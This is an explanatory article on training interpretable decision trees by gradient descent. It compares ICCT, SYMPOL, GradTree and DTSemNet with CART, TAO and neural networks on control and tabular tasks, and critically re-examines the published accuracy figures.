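Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the return, the total reward over an episode such as one drive or one landing.

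Control tasks are a severe test of hardening because each action affects what the agent observes next. Misclassifying one photograph doesn't affect the next, but a small steering error can put a car in a position that never came up in training, where its next action is likely to be worse.

Paleja and colleagues compared soft trees, the same trees after hardening, and ICCTs, which use hard single-feature tests throughout training. The six tasks were balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft, keeping a car in its lane, and three traffic simulations in which one car tries to smooth the flow of the others. In the trees compared below, each leaf computes a weighted sum of all the features. Hardening changed only the tests. All three trees for a task had the same number of leaves. The figures are average returns over five training runs.

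| Task | Leaves | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening | ICCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 1,000.0 | 84.0 | 1,000.0 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 289.0 | −126.6 | 300.5 |
| Lane keeping | 16 | 469.7 | −39,826.4 | 476.6 |
| Single-lane ring | 16 | 120.1 | 97.9 | 120.7 |
| Multi-lane ring | 16 | 1,243.8 | 639.6 | 1,248.6 |
| Figure-8 | 16 | 1,010.9 | 245.5 | 994.1 |

Hardening lowered the return on every task, and usually ruined the policy. A lunar landing counts as successful if the return is above 200, so hardening the soft tree left it unable to land. The lane-keeping return is so low because the reward keeps falling as the car moves away from the centre of the lane, and an episode can last 500 steps. Its standard error is over 21,000, so we can conclude little from it except that the car left the road.

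The ICCT's tests have the same form as the hardened tree's, yet its return is never more than 2% below the soft tree's. Good hard trees of this size evidently exist for all six tasks, but converting a soft tree doesn't produce them.

Fixed leaves add another problem. A soft tree with two fixed leaves balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps, but after hardening the pole fell after about five. This must be partly because a soft tree can blend its leaves. If one leaf pushes with a force of −3 and the other with +3, a routing probability of 0.55 gives a gentle push of 0.3, whereas the hardened tree can only push with −3 or +3. An ICCT with fixed leaves reached 984, but it needed 32 of them. On lane keeping, where both trees had 16 fixed leaves, the ICCT scored 374 and the soft tree 465, so a hard tree with fixed leaves can be worse than a soft one even without any conversion. Expert leaves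 removed this disadvantage in most of the tasks.

Paleja and colleagues also distilled networks into hard trees, which means training a tree to copy a network's actions. A CART tree trained on recordings of the network scored 155 on the pendulum and −359 on lane keeping with 256 leaves. Trees trained with DAgger did much better, scoring 777 on the pendulum with 32 leaves and 395 on lane keeping with 16. DAgger runs the tree, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches, and retrains the tree on those actions. On the figure-8 road, a DAgger tree scored 1,114, more than any ICCT and slightly more than the network it copied. The losses from distillation thus depend heavily on the training data, and a small hard tree can sometimes replace a network without scoring lower.

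### Choosing features at random

The ICCT picks the feature with the largest weight at each node and uses a softmax only to compute gradients. A common alternative is Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to every weight before the softmax:

share of feature k = exp((w_k + g_k)/τ) / sum over all features j of exp((w_j + g_j)/τ)

Each g is a fresh draw from a fixed Gumbel distribution, and τ is the temperature. The noise sometimes gives the largest share to a feature that doesn't have the largest weight. With weights of 2 and 1 and a temperature of 1, the second feature gets the larger share in 27% of draws.

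Paleja and colleagues replaced the ICCT's method with Gumbel-Softmax on two tasks and kept all other training settings the same. "One feature" and "two features" refer here to the leaves, since every node in an ICCT tests a single feature.

| Leaves use | Lane keeping, ICCT | Lane keeping, Gumbel-Softmax | Lunar lander, ICCT | Lunar lander, Gumbel-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 437.6 | −853.4 | 190.1 | 113.2 |
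| Two features | 458.5 | −560.6 | 258.4 | 161.7 |
| All features | 476.6 | 412.6 | 300.5 | 276.7 |

The noise lowered scores most when it also affected which features the leaves used. When the leaves used all the features and only the tests were noisy, the lane-keeping score fell by 64 points instead of about 1,000 or more. A steering rule that switches at random between the car's position and its speed is presumably very hard to improve. Making the noisy trees fully hard lowered five of the six scores further, so this method also brings back the gap in score between the trained tree and the readable one.

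Both versions used settings that suited the ICCT, so a tuned Gumbel-Softmax tree might do better. But GradTree also did much worse on tabular data when it drew its features at random.

### ICCTs against ordinary networks

Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested ICCTs on a simulated stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*. The car joins at the first ramp and must leave at the last one, as quickly as it safely can. The policy receives 19 measurements, mainly the distances and speeds of the nearest cars in four lanes, and controls the car's acceleration and steering. The table gives the average return over ten drives and the total number of unsafe lane changes.

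| Policy | Parameters | Return | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT, 4 leaves, two features per leaf | 49 | 910.93 | 0 |
| ICCT, 2 leaves, two features per leaf | 23 | 899.65 | 7 |
| Smallest network | 46 | 907.11 | 13 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901.29 | 0 |
| Largest network | 71,426 | 897.13 | 3 |

The best of the five ICCT sizes had 94% fewer parameters than the medium network and a return only about 1% higher. The other four ICCTs made between 7 and 30 unsafe lane changes. A network with 46 parameters also came within four points of the best ICCT's return, so trees are not the only models that can do well with few parameters. The best ICCT's advantages over that network are that it drove safely and that a person can follow its tests.

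On a harder simulation of Interstate 280 in California, two of the ICCTs with two features per leaf scored significantly higher than all three networks. The often-quoted figure that ICCTs outperform networks "by up to 33%" needs more caution, because it compares the best ICCT with the average network on one of the earlier traffic tasks, the multi-lane ring. The ICCT scored 1,281 and the three networks averaged 966, but the smallest network lowered that average with a score of 646. The ICCT's lead over the best network, which scored 1,240, was about 3%.

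### SYMPOL and the measured losses

In SYMPOL, Marton and colleagues replace the network in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a GradTree. Like the ICCT, SYMPOL trains a hard single-feature tree directly, but each leaf gives a fixed output. They compared it with trees distilled from a network and with soft trees hardened by Silva and colleagues' method. The table shows average test returns, which are total rewards, so a higher number is better even when it is negative.

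| Task | Network | Tree distilled from it | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −75 | −77 | −205 | −80 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −150 | −124 | −221 | −57 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 96 | −4 | −10 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −854 | −310 | −1,343 | −323 |

The distilled trees here have up to eight levels and an average of 292 nodes. With five levels and about 60 nodes, closer to SYMPOL's 50 nodes, they did worse on four tasks and slightly better on the mountain car.

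Marton and colleagues measure the loss from conversion by comparing the trained model's return in validation with the final tree's return in testing. They use Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the underlying values. A d above 0.8 usually counts as large. The average d over the five tasks was 2.5 for distilled trees with eight levels, 3.4 for those with five levels, 3.1 for hardened soft trees and −0.02 for SYMPOL.

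The measure can make a small loss look large when returns hardly vary. On CartPole, the deeper distilled tree lost 24 points out of 500 and got a value of 1.2. Averaging the measure across tasks also lets gains and losses cancel out, which is partly why SYMPOL's average is close to zero. Its return fell from −9 in validation to −57 in testing on the lunar lander, and rose from 87 to 94 on the mountain car. SYMPOL has no conversion step, so these shifts must come from ordinary variation between validation and testing. The hardened trees' losses on CartPole and the pendulum are far too large to come from such variation.

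Marton describes SYMPOL as interpretable reinforcement learning "without information loss". Conversion loses nothing because training optimises the same tree that people read. However, the tree can still perform worse than a network. On the lunar lander, the network scored 241 and SYMPOL scored −57, far below a successful landing. Direct training avoids the loss from hardening a finished model, but the policy still has to fit into a small tree with a constant action in each leaf.

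Losses from distillation also vary with the task and the training algorithm. In MiniGrid, a set of puzzles on a grid of squares, distilled trees with eight levels matched the network to within 0.003 on three of the five puzzles and beat it on a fourth. Single-feature tests suit these puzzles because each square either contains an object or doesn't. When Marton and colleagues trained the networks with a different algorithm, A2C, the CartPole network still scored 500, but the tree distilled from it scored only 223 instead of 476. A network's own return is therefore evidently not enough to predict how well a tree will copy it. Marton and colleagues suggest that A2C produces less settled policies that are harder to copy, but say that this needs further experiments.

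Training a hard tree directly is unstable, so SYMPOL collects more experience between updates as training goes on, eventually 128 times as much as at the start, and enlarges its batches at the same rate. It also continually shrinks the scores that decide which feature each node tests, so that no feature becomes too dominant to replace. A full-size neural network estimates future rewards during training, but the finished policy doesn't use it. Removing any of these measures lowered the average return.

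### The dispute over the straight-through estimator

ICCT and SYMPOL depend on the straight-through estimator, which uses hard decisions for prediction and a smooth substitute for gradients. In *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, Panda and colleagues object that this substitute updates the nodes with the wrong signal. Errors may then build up over many training steps, particularly in reinforcement learning.

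They make the argument for trees that predict numbers and have a small linear model in every leaf. DTSemNet, their encoding of an oblique tree as a network, gives each leaf a score, and the tree uses the prediction of the leaf with the highest score. A small change in the scores usually leaves the winner the same, so the true gradient is zero. The simplest straight-through estimator pretends that a leaf's selection rises one for one with its score. The slope of the loss with respect to leaf j's score then becomes

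(slope of the loss with respect to the prediction) × (prediction of leaf j)

Suppose the correct answer is 5, and three leaves predict 4, 5 and 50. The tree currently selects the first. With squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction is 2 × (4 − 5) = −2, so the slopes for the three scores are −8, −10 and −100. Gradient descent raises all three scores, and raises the worst leaf's score by far the most. The estimator works as if the tree could add some of the third leaf's 50 to its current prediction of 4, but the tree can only swap one leaf for another.

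Panda and colleagues tested the effect on a tree with five levels and two inputs. They copied every parameter from a teacher tree except the weights at the root, then trained those weights on 30,000 of the teacher's predictions. The weights settled on the wrong values with the straight-through estimator, but moved steadily towards the right ones with the method Panda and colleagues had developed.

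The objection applies less to GradTree, and so to SYMPOL. In GradTree's routing formula, zeros cancel every node that the input doesn't reach, so those nodes receive no gradient. For a node on the path, the gradient depends, as it should, on the difference between the leaf that the input reached and the leaf it would have reached on the other side. GradTree still substitutes the sigmoid's slope for that of a hard step, so some mismatch remains, but distant leaves can't distort the update as they do in the example.

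### Annealed Top-k training

DTSemNet needs no estimator for classification. For numerical predictions, Panda and colleagues replace the estimator with annealed Top-k training:

1. Keep the k leaves with the highest scores, starting with k = 4, and turn their scores into shares with a softmax.
2. Predict the average of those leaves, weighted by the shares.
3. Update the tests and the k leaves by ordinary gradient descent, and reduce k as training continues.
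4. When k reaches 1, freeze the tests and train only the leaves. At first each leaf also learns from inputs for which it is the second choice, and later only from the inputs that reach it.

In the example, suppose the leaves that predict 4 and 5 have equal scores and are the top two. Their average prediction is 4.5, which is too low. Ordinary gradient descent lowers the score of the leaf that predicts 4 and raises the score of the leaf that predicts 5, and the leaf that predicts 50 has no influence.

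On CTSlice, a dataset with 384 features from medical scans, this reduced the root mean squared error from 1.45 with the straight-through estimator to 1.09. TAO, which trains one node at a time, reached 1.16. The gain over the straight-through estimator was largest on CTSlice. The estimator's error was 15% higher than the new method's on the Pol dataset, and the two were within 7% of each other on the other 13 datasets.

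The straight-through tree did badly on CTSlice mainly because it left many of its 32 leaves almost unused. Under the estimator, only the selected leaf learns from each input. If a change in the tests then sends the input to another leaf, that leaf has had no practice with it and makes a large error, so training tends to send the input back. To test this explanation, Panda and colleagues built a hybrid that routes inputs by Top-k but trains only one leaf per input. In a single training run, the number of leaves that ended up with more than 180 training examples was:

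- 20 with Top-k
- 15 with the hybrid
- 8 with the straight-through estimator

Training several leaves at once therefore helped, but the difference between 15 and 8 suggests that the signal to the tests mattered more.

Panda and colleagues call the procedure approximation-free because, at every value of k, the gradient belongs to the function that makes the prediction. That is correct, but the function changes as k falls. While k is above 1, the tree is partly soft, and training never updates the tests in the fully hard tree that the user receives. Top-k hardens the tree gradually and corrects the leaves at the end. Its good results suggest that hardening does little harm when training has time to adapt the tree.

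In control tasks with up to 10 discrete actions and 32 inputs, DTSemNet matched the returns of neural networks and clearly outperformed other trees. This supports the case for exact gradients, though DTSemNet also has the advantage of oblique splits over ICCT and VIPER. For continuous actions such as steering, Top-k again did best, but Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of architecture matters less there. Paleja and colleagues designed the ICCT for continuous control, so the objection to the straight-through estimator matters least in practice in one of the estimator's main uses.

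### A theorem about trees and shallow networks

*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, January 2026) considers a function that equals 1 inside a region made of axis-aligned boxes and 0 outside it, as a hard tree with two classes does. It proves that this function has infinite complexity, by the paper's measure, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. This may not mean that hard trees and neural networks are fundamentally incompatible.

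The relevant norm is Radon total variation. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) describes it as the smallest sum of squared weights that lets such networks approximate a function as closely as desired. For a function of one input, it is roughly the total change in slope. A ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.1 has a slope that goes from 0 to 10 and back to 0, so the total change is 20. For a ramp of width 0.01, it is 200. A hard threshold is a ramp of width zero, so its norm is infinite.

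Kumar proves that a tree with sigmoid tests also has infinite cost if it has more than one input and at least two levels, so the theorem doesn't distinguish hard trees from soft ones or show that hardening loses accuracy. Blurring the whole region evenly in all directions makes the cost finite, but the bound on it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, and it concerns networks that reproduce trees, whereas distillation trains trees to reproduce networks.

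A shallow network with limited weights can't output exactly the 0s and 1s of a hard tree, but it can still make the same decisions. With limited weights, Kumar constructs a smooth score that equals 1 inside a given box and nowhere else, so comparing the score with 1 recovers the box exactly. DTSemNet, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and finite weights, relies on the same distinction between scores and decisions.

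Kumar treats low cost as a form of interpretability because it means the boundaries are geometrically simple. This is hard to reconcile with how people read trees. A rule that approves applicants aged 30 to 60 with balances between 10,000 and 50,000 has infinite cost, but anyone can apply it with four comparisons.

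## Accuracy on tabular data

GradTree and DTSemNet are meant to build a more accurate single tree than CART. The strongest models for tabular data, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, add up the outputs of many trees, so a single tree could beat CART easily and still be much less accurate than they are. Researchers have often compared single trees, but the results are hard to interpret because most comparisons change several things at once.

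### GradTree against conventional trees

Marton and colleagues tested GradTree on 22 datasets with two classes and 14 with more. They scored the methods by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. They compared GradTree with CART; GeneticTree, which evolves a population of trees by random changes and selection; and DL8.5, which searches for the best possible tree of a given depth. They included Yang and colleagues' deep neural decision trees only on the 16 datasets with at most 12 features.

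| Method | Two classes: datasets won | Two classes: average F1 | More classes: datasets won | More classes: average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradTree | 13 of 22 | 0.77 | 5 of 14 | 0.70 |
| CART | 6 of 22 | 0.75 | 8 of 14 | 0.72 |
| DL8.5 | 0 of 22 | 0.72 | 0 of 13 | 0.63 |
| GeneticTree | 2 of 22 | 0.67 | 0 of 14 | 0.55 |
| Deep neural decision trees | 1 of 9 | 0.76 | 1 of 7 | 0.52 |

The last row is easy to misread because it covers fewer datasets than the other rows. On the same nine two-class datasets, GradTree averaged 0.80 and CART 0.78, both higher than the deep neural decision trees.

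GradTree's average F1 on two-class data is 0.016 higher than CART's, and five datasets (Echocardiogram, Heart Disease, Absenteeism, Horse Colic and Loan House) contribute over 90% of that lead. On the other 17, the two averages are practically equal. The largest gap is on Echocardiogram, the heart-attack data that Marton uses to illustrate the weakness of greedy splitting, where GradTree scores 0.66 and CART 0.56. Scores on that dataset varied between runs by about as much as the gap.

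On datasets with more than two classes, CART was ahead of GradTree by 2.3 points. The whole gap comes from the seven datasets with more than 12 features, since the two methods had the same average on the other seven. Marton and colleagues attribute it to GradTree's dense representation, in which every extra feature adds parameters to each node and every extra class adds parameters to each leaf. GradTree stayed ahead of CART on the two-class datasets with more than 12 features, so a large number of features alone does not explain the gap.

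GeneticTree probably scored low because it tends to produce very small trees, which averaged seven nodes on two-class data. It scored below 0.5 on seven of the two-class datasets. A model that never predicts one of the two classes can't score above 0.5, so some of its trees may have predicted the same class for nearly every input.

GradTree also had a smaller gap between training and test scores on two-class data, 0.05 compared with CART's 0.18. Marton and colleagues conclude that it is less prone to overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the training data. But GeneticTree's gap was 0.20, and a tree with seven nodes can memorise little, so the gap presumably reflects other differences as well.

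CART is a fairly weak baseline. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which greedy trees were 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than optimal ones on average, and up to 10 points less on some datasets. DL8.5 scored below CART in the GradTree comparison only because it was limited to about four levels and Marton and colleagues had to sort each numerical feature into five bins for it.

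In *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms*, Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues (2019) started with CART trees and used TAO to improve their single-feature tests one node at a time. Across 17 tables, accuracy was 1.2 points higher than with one version of CART and 1.6 points higher than with another. GradTree's F1 gain on two-class data is about the same size, although F1 and accuracy aren't directly comparable. Better training of single-feature trees therefore seems to add a point or two on average, with or without gradient descent.

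GradTree is also slower than CART. It took about 35 seconds on average, while CART took less than a second on every dataset. Babbar and colleagues' SPLIT searches the upper levels of a tree thoroughly and chooses splits greedily further down, where this does little harm. It is over 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods and almost as accurate. The GradTree comparison predates SPLIT by two years.

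### DTSemNet's wins on small datasets

*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* reports accuracy on 14 tabular classification datasets for trees with at most four levels, averaged over 100 runs. DTSemNet came first or tied for first on all 14. Its average lead was about one percentage point over DGT (dense gradient trees), an oblique tree trained with straight-through gradients, six points over TAO and eight over CART. On Balance Scale, where the task is to use weights and their distances from the pivot to predict which way a pair of scales will tip, DTSemNet reached 90.2% with two levels, while CART reached 74.9% with four.

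The leads over TAO and CART are misleading. Panda and colleagues describe TAO as a method for oblique trees, but the TAO scores they use, copied from a comparison that Costa (2025) reprints in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Evolutionary Decision Trees*, are almost certainly from axis-aligned trees. In that comparison, a two-level TAO tree classified 71.5% of the Balance Scale training data correctly, and GOSDT, which searches for the best axis-aligned tree, classified 73.9% correctly. An oblique tree should do far better than either. Zharmagambetov and colleagues' three-level oblique TAO trees reached 88.5% on test data.

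The CART scores come from the same source and have the same four-level limit. This especially hurts CART on Optical Recognition, where 16 leaves have to separate ten handwritten digits with single-feature tests. Six datasets appear in both comparisons, so it is possible to put DTSemNet next to CART trees without a depth limit and TAO trees that are known to be oblique:

| Dataset | DTSemNet | CART, at most four levels | CART, no limit | TAO, as copied | TAO, oblique |
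|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance Scale | 90.2% | 74.9% | 79.6% | 77.4% | 88.5% |
| Banknote Authentication | 99.8% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 99.2% |
| Blood Transfusion | 78.5% | 77.1% | 76.5% | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Car Evaluation | 93.3% | 84.3% | 96.5% | 84.5% | 91.6% |
| Breast Cancer | 97.2% | 94.7% | 93.6% | 94.7% | 97.7% |
| Optical Recognition | 93.3% | 53.2% | 85.2% | 64.6% | 91.3% |

DTSemNet's average lead over TAO on these datasets falls from 9.6 points to 0.9, and its lead over CART falls from 12.4 points to 4.1. CART is more accurate than DTSemNet on Car Evaluation. The results in the new columns aren't perfectly comparable with DTSemNet's, because the two groups divided the data differently and four of the six oblique TAO trees were deeper than DTSemNet's. The original comparison with CART is fair if the aim is a tree with at most four levels, but a reader could easily mistake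 CART's accuracy under that limit for the best it can achieve.

Balance Scale also shows how much of a gain comes from the type of split. Four-level GOSDT trees reached 78.3% in Costa's comparison, so better training of single-feature tests adds about three points to CART's 74.9%. Oblique TAO trees add about ten more points, and DTSemNet adds another two.

Most tables benefit much less from oblique splits. Zharmagambetov and colleagues trained both axis-aligned and oblique trees with TAO, which largely separates the effect of the split from that of the training algorithm. On their 17 tables, oblique trees were 1.3 points more accurate on average. The difference ranged from a gain of 6.3 points on Balance Scale to a loss of 5.1 on Car Evaluation. An oblique tree can represent anything that an axis-aligned tree of the same shape can, so the loss must come from training, the sparsity penalty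 or the smaller size of the oblique trees.

Several of the 14 datasets are also very small. Both Acute Inflammations datasets have 120 examples, and nearly every method gets 99% or 100% on them. The Sonar dataset has 208 examples. If a fifth are used for testing, each test example changes accuracy by 2.4 points, more than DTSemNet's 1.3-point lead over DGT. Averaging 100 runs reduces the noise from random initialization and random data splits, but every run draws on the same 208 examples.

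### Larger classification datasets

Panda and colleagues also tested trees of four to ten levels on eight larger datasets, all tabular except MNIST. DTSemNet came first on all eight, with an average lead of 1.4 points over DGT and 1.0 over TAO. This time the TAO scores were for oblique trees and came from the 2018 paper by TAO's developers.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues later reported better TAO scores on some of these datasets. On the five datasets with the same names in both papers (Segment, Pendigits, Connect4, SensIT and Letter), DTSemNet and the newer TAO trees both average 89.7% accuracy. TAO had more training examples on all five, so DTSemNet may still be more accurate when both are trained on the same data, but the published scores don't show this.

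Copied scores for CART vary even more. On Letter, where the task is to recognise 26 letters from 16 measurements, Panda and colleagues list CART at 70.1%, a figure from the DGT paper, while Zharmagambetov and colleagues got 86.1%. DTSemNet's 89.2% is 19 points above the first figure and 3 points above the second. The number of training examples again differs (10,500 for DTSemNet and 16,000 for Zharmagambetov and colleagues), but that can hardly explain the 16-point difference between the two CART scores.

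The comparison with DGT is more reliable, because Panda and colleagues ran DGT themselves on the 14 small datasets and four of the larger ones. DTSemNet was more accurate mainly because it fitted the training data better. On Letter, it reached 95.0% training accuracy, compared with DGT's 89.8%. This is what one would expect from exact gradients, since their purpose is to make the tree easier to train. The gap between training and test accuracy, which the later paper measured directly, was about the same for both. Panda and colleagues had first thought that DTSemNet generalised better, because in *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* its loss on MNIST rose less than DGT's when they changed the trained weights slightly. Many researchers take a smaller rise as a sign of good generalisation.

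More elaborate routers added little accuracy on tabular data. Panda and colleagues trained adaptive neural trees, which have small neural networks at their nodes, on the same datasets. On the seven tabular datasets, the soft version of these trees averaged 86.8%, while DTSemNet, a hard tree with one weighted sum per node, averaged 86.4%. Hardening the adaptive neural trees lowered their average to 83.6% and made their accuracy very unstable on some datasets.

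### Regression and the effect of linear leaves

Panda and colleagues tested numerical predictions on 15 datasets using root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of the errors. DTSemNet with annealed Top-k training had the lowest or joint lowest error on 13 datasets. It beat TAO on four of the five datasets that had TAO scores.

These trees have a linear model in each leaf, while each CART leaf predicts a constant. Suppose an outcome rises linearly from 0 to 100 as one feature goes from 0 to 1. A single linear leaf predicts it perfectly without any splits. A CART tree with 16 leaves approximates it in steps of 6.25, with a root-mean-square error of about 1.8. A comparison with CART therefore measures the combined effect of different splits, leaves and training methods.

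To test how much of DTSemNet's advantage over DGT came from the leaves, Panda and colleagues added linear leaves to DGT. In their conference paper, the straight-through version of DTSemNet had an average error over seven datasets that was 10% lower than ordinary DGT's, but only 3.7% lower than that of DGT with linear leaves. They attribute two thirds of the original advantage to the leaves.

CTSlice, the medical-scan dataset with 384 features, is one of five with enough published results to separate most of the changes, and it shows the largest differences:

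| Tree | Split | Leaves | Error on CTSlice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART, in Panda and colleagues | one feature | constant | 5.78 |
| CART, in Zharmagambetov and colleagues | one feature | constant | 2.69 |
| TAO, axis-aligned | one feature | constant | 2.66 |
| DGT | weighted sum | constant | 2.30 |
| TAO, oblique | weighted sum | constant | 1.54 |
| DGT with linear leaves | weighted sum | linear | 1.78 |
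| TAO with linear leaves | weighted sum | linear | 1.16 |
| DTSemNet with Top-k | weighted sum | linear | 1.09 |

The two CART results differ by more than a factor of two, and Panda and colleagues copied the worse one. Among the TAO trees, switching from single features to weighted sums reduces the error by 1.12, and linear leaves reduce it by another 0.38. DTSemNet improves on TAO by 0.07. The trees also differ in size, so these differences are approximate, but the type of split clearly has the largest effect here.

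CTSlice also distorts the averages. Panda and colleagues report that CART's error averages 101% above the best result on the five datasets with TAO scores. Without CTSlice, the figure is 19%. On Microsoft, the largest of the 15 datasets (about 579,000 training examples), CART tied with DTSemNet and both other oblique methods at 0.77.

### Ensembles and the strongest models for tables

None of these comparisons includes XGBoost or CatBoost. Both use gradient boosting, which trains trees one after another, each to correct the errors that remain. If the true value is 10 and the trees so far add up to 7, the next tree is trained to predict the missing 3. The trees are usually small and easy to read one at a time, but the prediction is the sum of all of them.

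Marton writes that boosted ensembles are still considered the state of the art for tabular data, and attributes this partly to their single-feature splits. Designers of neural trees who wanted to compete with boosting have therefore built ensembles too.

One of the best known is NODE (neural oblivious decision ensembles), which Popov, Morozov and Babenko introduced in 2019. An oblivious tree applies the same test at every node on a level, so a tree with six levels has six different tests where an ordinary full tree has 63. In NODE, those tests are soft and oblique. An input goes through four steps:

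1. At each level, entmax (which GradTree also uses) turns a list of scores, one per feature, into weights that add up to 1.
2. The tree computes the weighted sum of the features and compares it with the level's threshold.
3. A two-class version of entmax turns the result into a share for each branch. Unlike a sigmoid, it can output exactly 0 or 1.
4. As in other soft trees, each leaf counts in proportion to the product of the shares along its path.

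Suppose a three-level tree sends shares of 1, 0.7 and 0 to the right at successive levels. Only two of its eight leaves then contribute. The leaf at right, right, left gets 0.7, and the leaf at right, left, left gets 0.3.

Sharing tests makes a tree quick to compute but rigid. On the heart-attack data, an oblivious tree has to apply both wall-motion thresholds to every patient, so it needs three levels and eight leaves, while the ordinary tree needs only four leaves. Marton and colleagues therefore consider oblivious trees suitable only as parts of an ensemble. NODE is also the hardest of these models to interpret because it combines weighted sums, soft routing and many trees.

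A later variant by Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg makes the splits axis-aligned by gradually lowering a temperature until each uses a single feature. The same gradual hardening came close to GradTree when Marton and colleagues compared single trees on two-class problems, but with more than two classes it averaged an F1 of 0.60, compared with GradTree's 0.70.

GRANDE, the ensemble version of GradTree, keeps the hard single-feature tests that seem to suit tables. Marton tested it against XGBoost, CatBoost and NODE and describes its results on complex tabular data as state of the art, but still considers boosted trees the standard for new tabular models to beat. The benchmark studies behind that view date from 2022 to 2024, so they can't show how neural trees compare with newer tabular models, including those pretrained on many datasets. One practical advantage of gradient training over boosting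 is that GRANDE can be part of a larger network that also processes images or text.

Single neural trees have matched or beaten CART, and DTSemNet has roughly matched the best oblique trees. The claim that neural trees compete with XGBoost and CatBoost depends on ensembles, such as the 1,024 trees in GRANDE's phishing model. A single tree can also be hard to read. DTSemNet's two-level tree for Balance Scale has three tests with 15 numbers in total, which a person can check by hand, but its tree for CTSlice has 31 tests and 32 linear leaves. Each test and each leaf has 384 weights and a constant, for a total of 24,255 numbers.

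## Many simple tests or a few complex ones

Someone who wants to understand all of DTSemNet's tree for CTSlice has to read its 24,255 numbers. Explaining a single decision, such as a loan applicant's rejection, requires only one path through a tree. The amount to read is then roughly the number of tests on that path times the number of features in each test.

| Full tree | Tests on a path | Features per test | Feature terms on a path | Feature terms in the whole tree |
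|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned, eight levels | 8 | 1 | 8 | 255 |
| Oblique, three levels, long sums | 3 | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| Oblique, three levels, short sums | 3 | 2 | 6 | 14 |

The oblique tree with long sums has by far the most terms per path, but it is smaller overall than the axis-aligned tree. An applicant would prefer the axis-aligned tree, while an auditor who must check every test might not. Short sums suit both, but only by a small margin, since an oblique path with three features per test already has nine terms.

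The count gives the same weight to looking up an age as to multiplying it by 0.37. Eight single-feature tests need eight comparisons and no arithmetic. Three tests that use 20 features each need 60 multiplications and 57 additions in total, plus a comparison with a threshold for each test. With two features per test, the arithmetic falls to six multiplications and three additions.

Axis-aligned paths can also be shorter than they look, because tests on the same feature merge. "Age above 20", "age below 60" and "age above 35" combine into "age between 35 and 60". Tests on two weighted sums merge this way only if the weights are proportional.

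The count also does not reflect whether the features share a unit or are correlated, although both affect how easily a reader can interpret a weight. It is still useful for comparing trees on the same data, but it does not measure how well people understand them.

### Removing weights where every path passes

The exponent α in Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's sparsity penalty controls whether training removes more weights near the root, where every path starts, or near the leaves. Two of their Fashion-MNIST trees, each with 11 tests on 400 learned features, show how much this affects path length.

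| | α = −0.25 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at the root | 341 | 122 |
| Nonzero parameters in the tree | 1,701 | 1,298 |
| Average weights on a path | 806 | 491 |
| Test error | 13.0% | 11.7% |

The path averages come from adding up the weights on each path and counting each path by the number of training images that take it. The α = 1 tree is 24% smaller in total, but its average path is 39% shorter. (The overall strength of the penalty, λ, also differs between the two trees.)

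With λ fixed at 1, raising α from −1 to 0.6 cut the number of nonzero parameters from around 5,000 to 220. Beyond some value of α, the root loses all its weights and the tree collapses, so a user has to search for a good combination of λ and α. A path with 491 weights is still much too long to read as a series of sums.

### Tests that fit on a drawing

The same two researchers recommend a limit of two features per test in *Bivariate Decision Trees* (2024). They argue that these trees are typically more accurate than single-feature trees, and enough smaller to make up for the slightly harder tests. Each test can be drawn as a line on a scatter plot of its two features, so a reader can see which side the applicant's point is on without multiplying anything.

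The greedy method, BiCART, takes every pair of features and tries a fixed set of directions for the splitting line. Each direction turns the pair into one new column, and CART searches all the columns for the best threshold. With 14 features there are 91 pairs, so eight directions produce 728 new columns. A second method, BiTAO, improves the finished tree with TAO.

In *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (October 2025), Nakul Upadhya and Eldan Cohen replace the straight line in each test with a learned curve, which they call a shape function. For a single feature, the curve determines which ranges of values go left and which go right. A bank could then reject both very young and very old applicants with one test, whereas an axis-aligned tree needs two.

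Their algorithm, ShapeCART, learns a curve for every feature at a node and keeps the best one:

1. Grow a small CART tree on that feature alone. Its leaves divide the feature's range into bins.
2. Assign each bin to the left or right branch, then reassign bins one at a time as long as this makes the branches purer.

Suppose the first step divides 400 past applicants by age into four bins of 100, with repayment rates of 20%, 80%, 90% and 30% from youngest to oldest. The best single threshold separates the youngest bin from the rest. This reduces Gini impurity times the number of applicants, a standard measure of how mixed the classes are, from 198 to 165. Sending the youngest and oldest bins to one branch and the middle two to the other reduces it to 126. The second step starts from an assignment at least as good as the small tree's first split, so the curve always separates the training data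 at a node at least as well as CART's best threshold.

In an example with artificial data, Upadhya and Cohen show that an axis-aligned tree uses six tests to classify every point correctly, while a tree of curves uses two. They also prove that this difference can be arbitrarily large. In their proof, the label depends on the sign of a cosine that completes ω full waves along one feature. One cosine-shaped test separates the classes, but an axis-aligned tree needs a threshold at every change of sign. They count ω + 1 changes, but there are 2ω, so the difference is larger than they claim.

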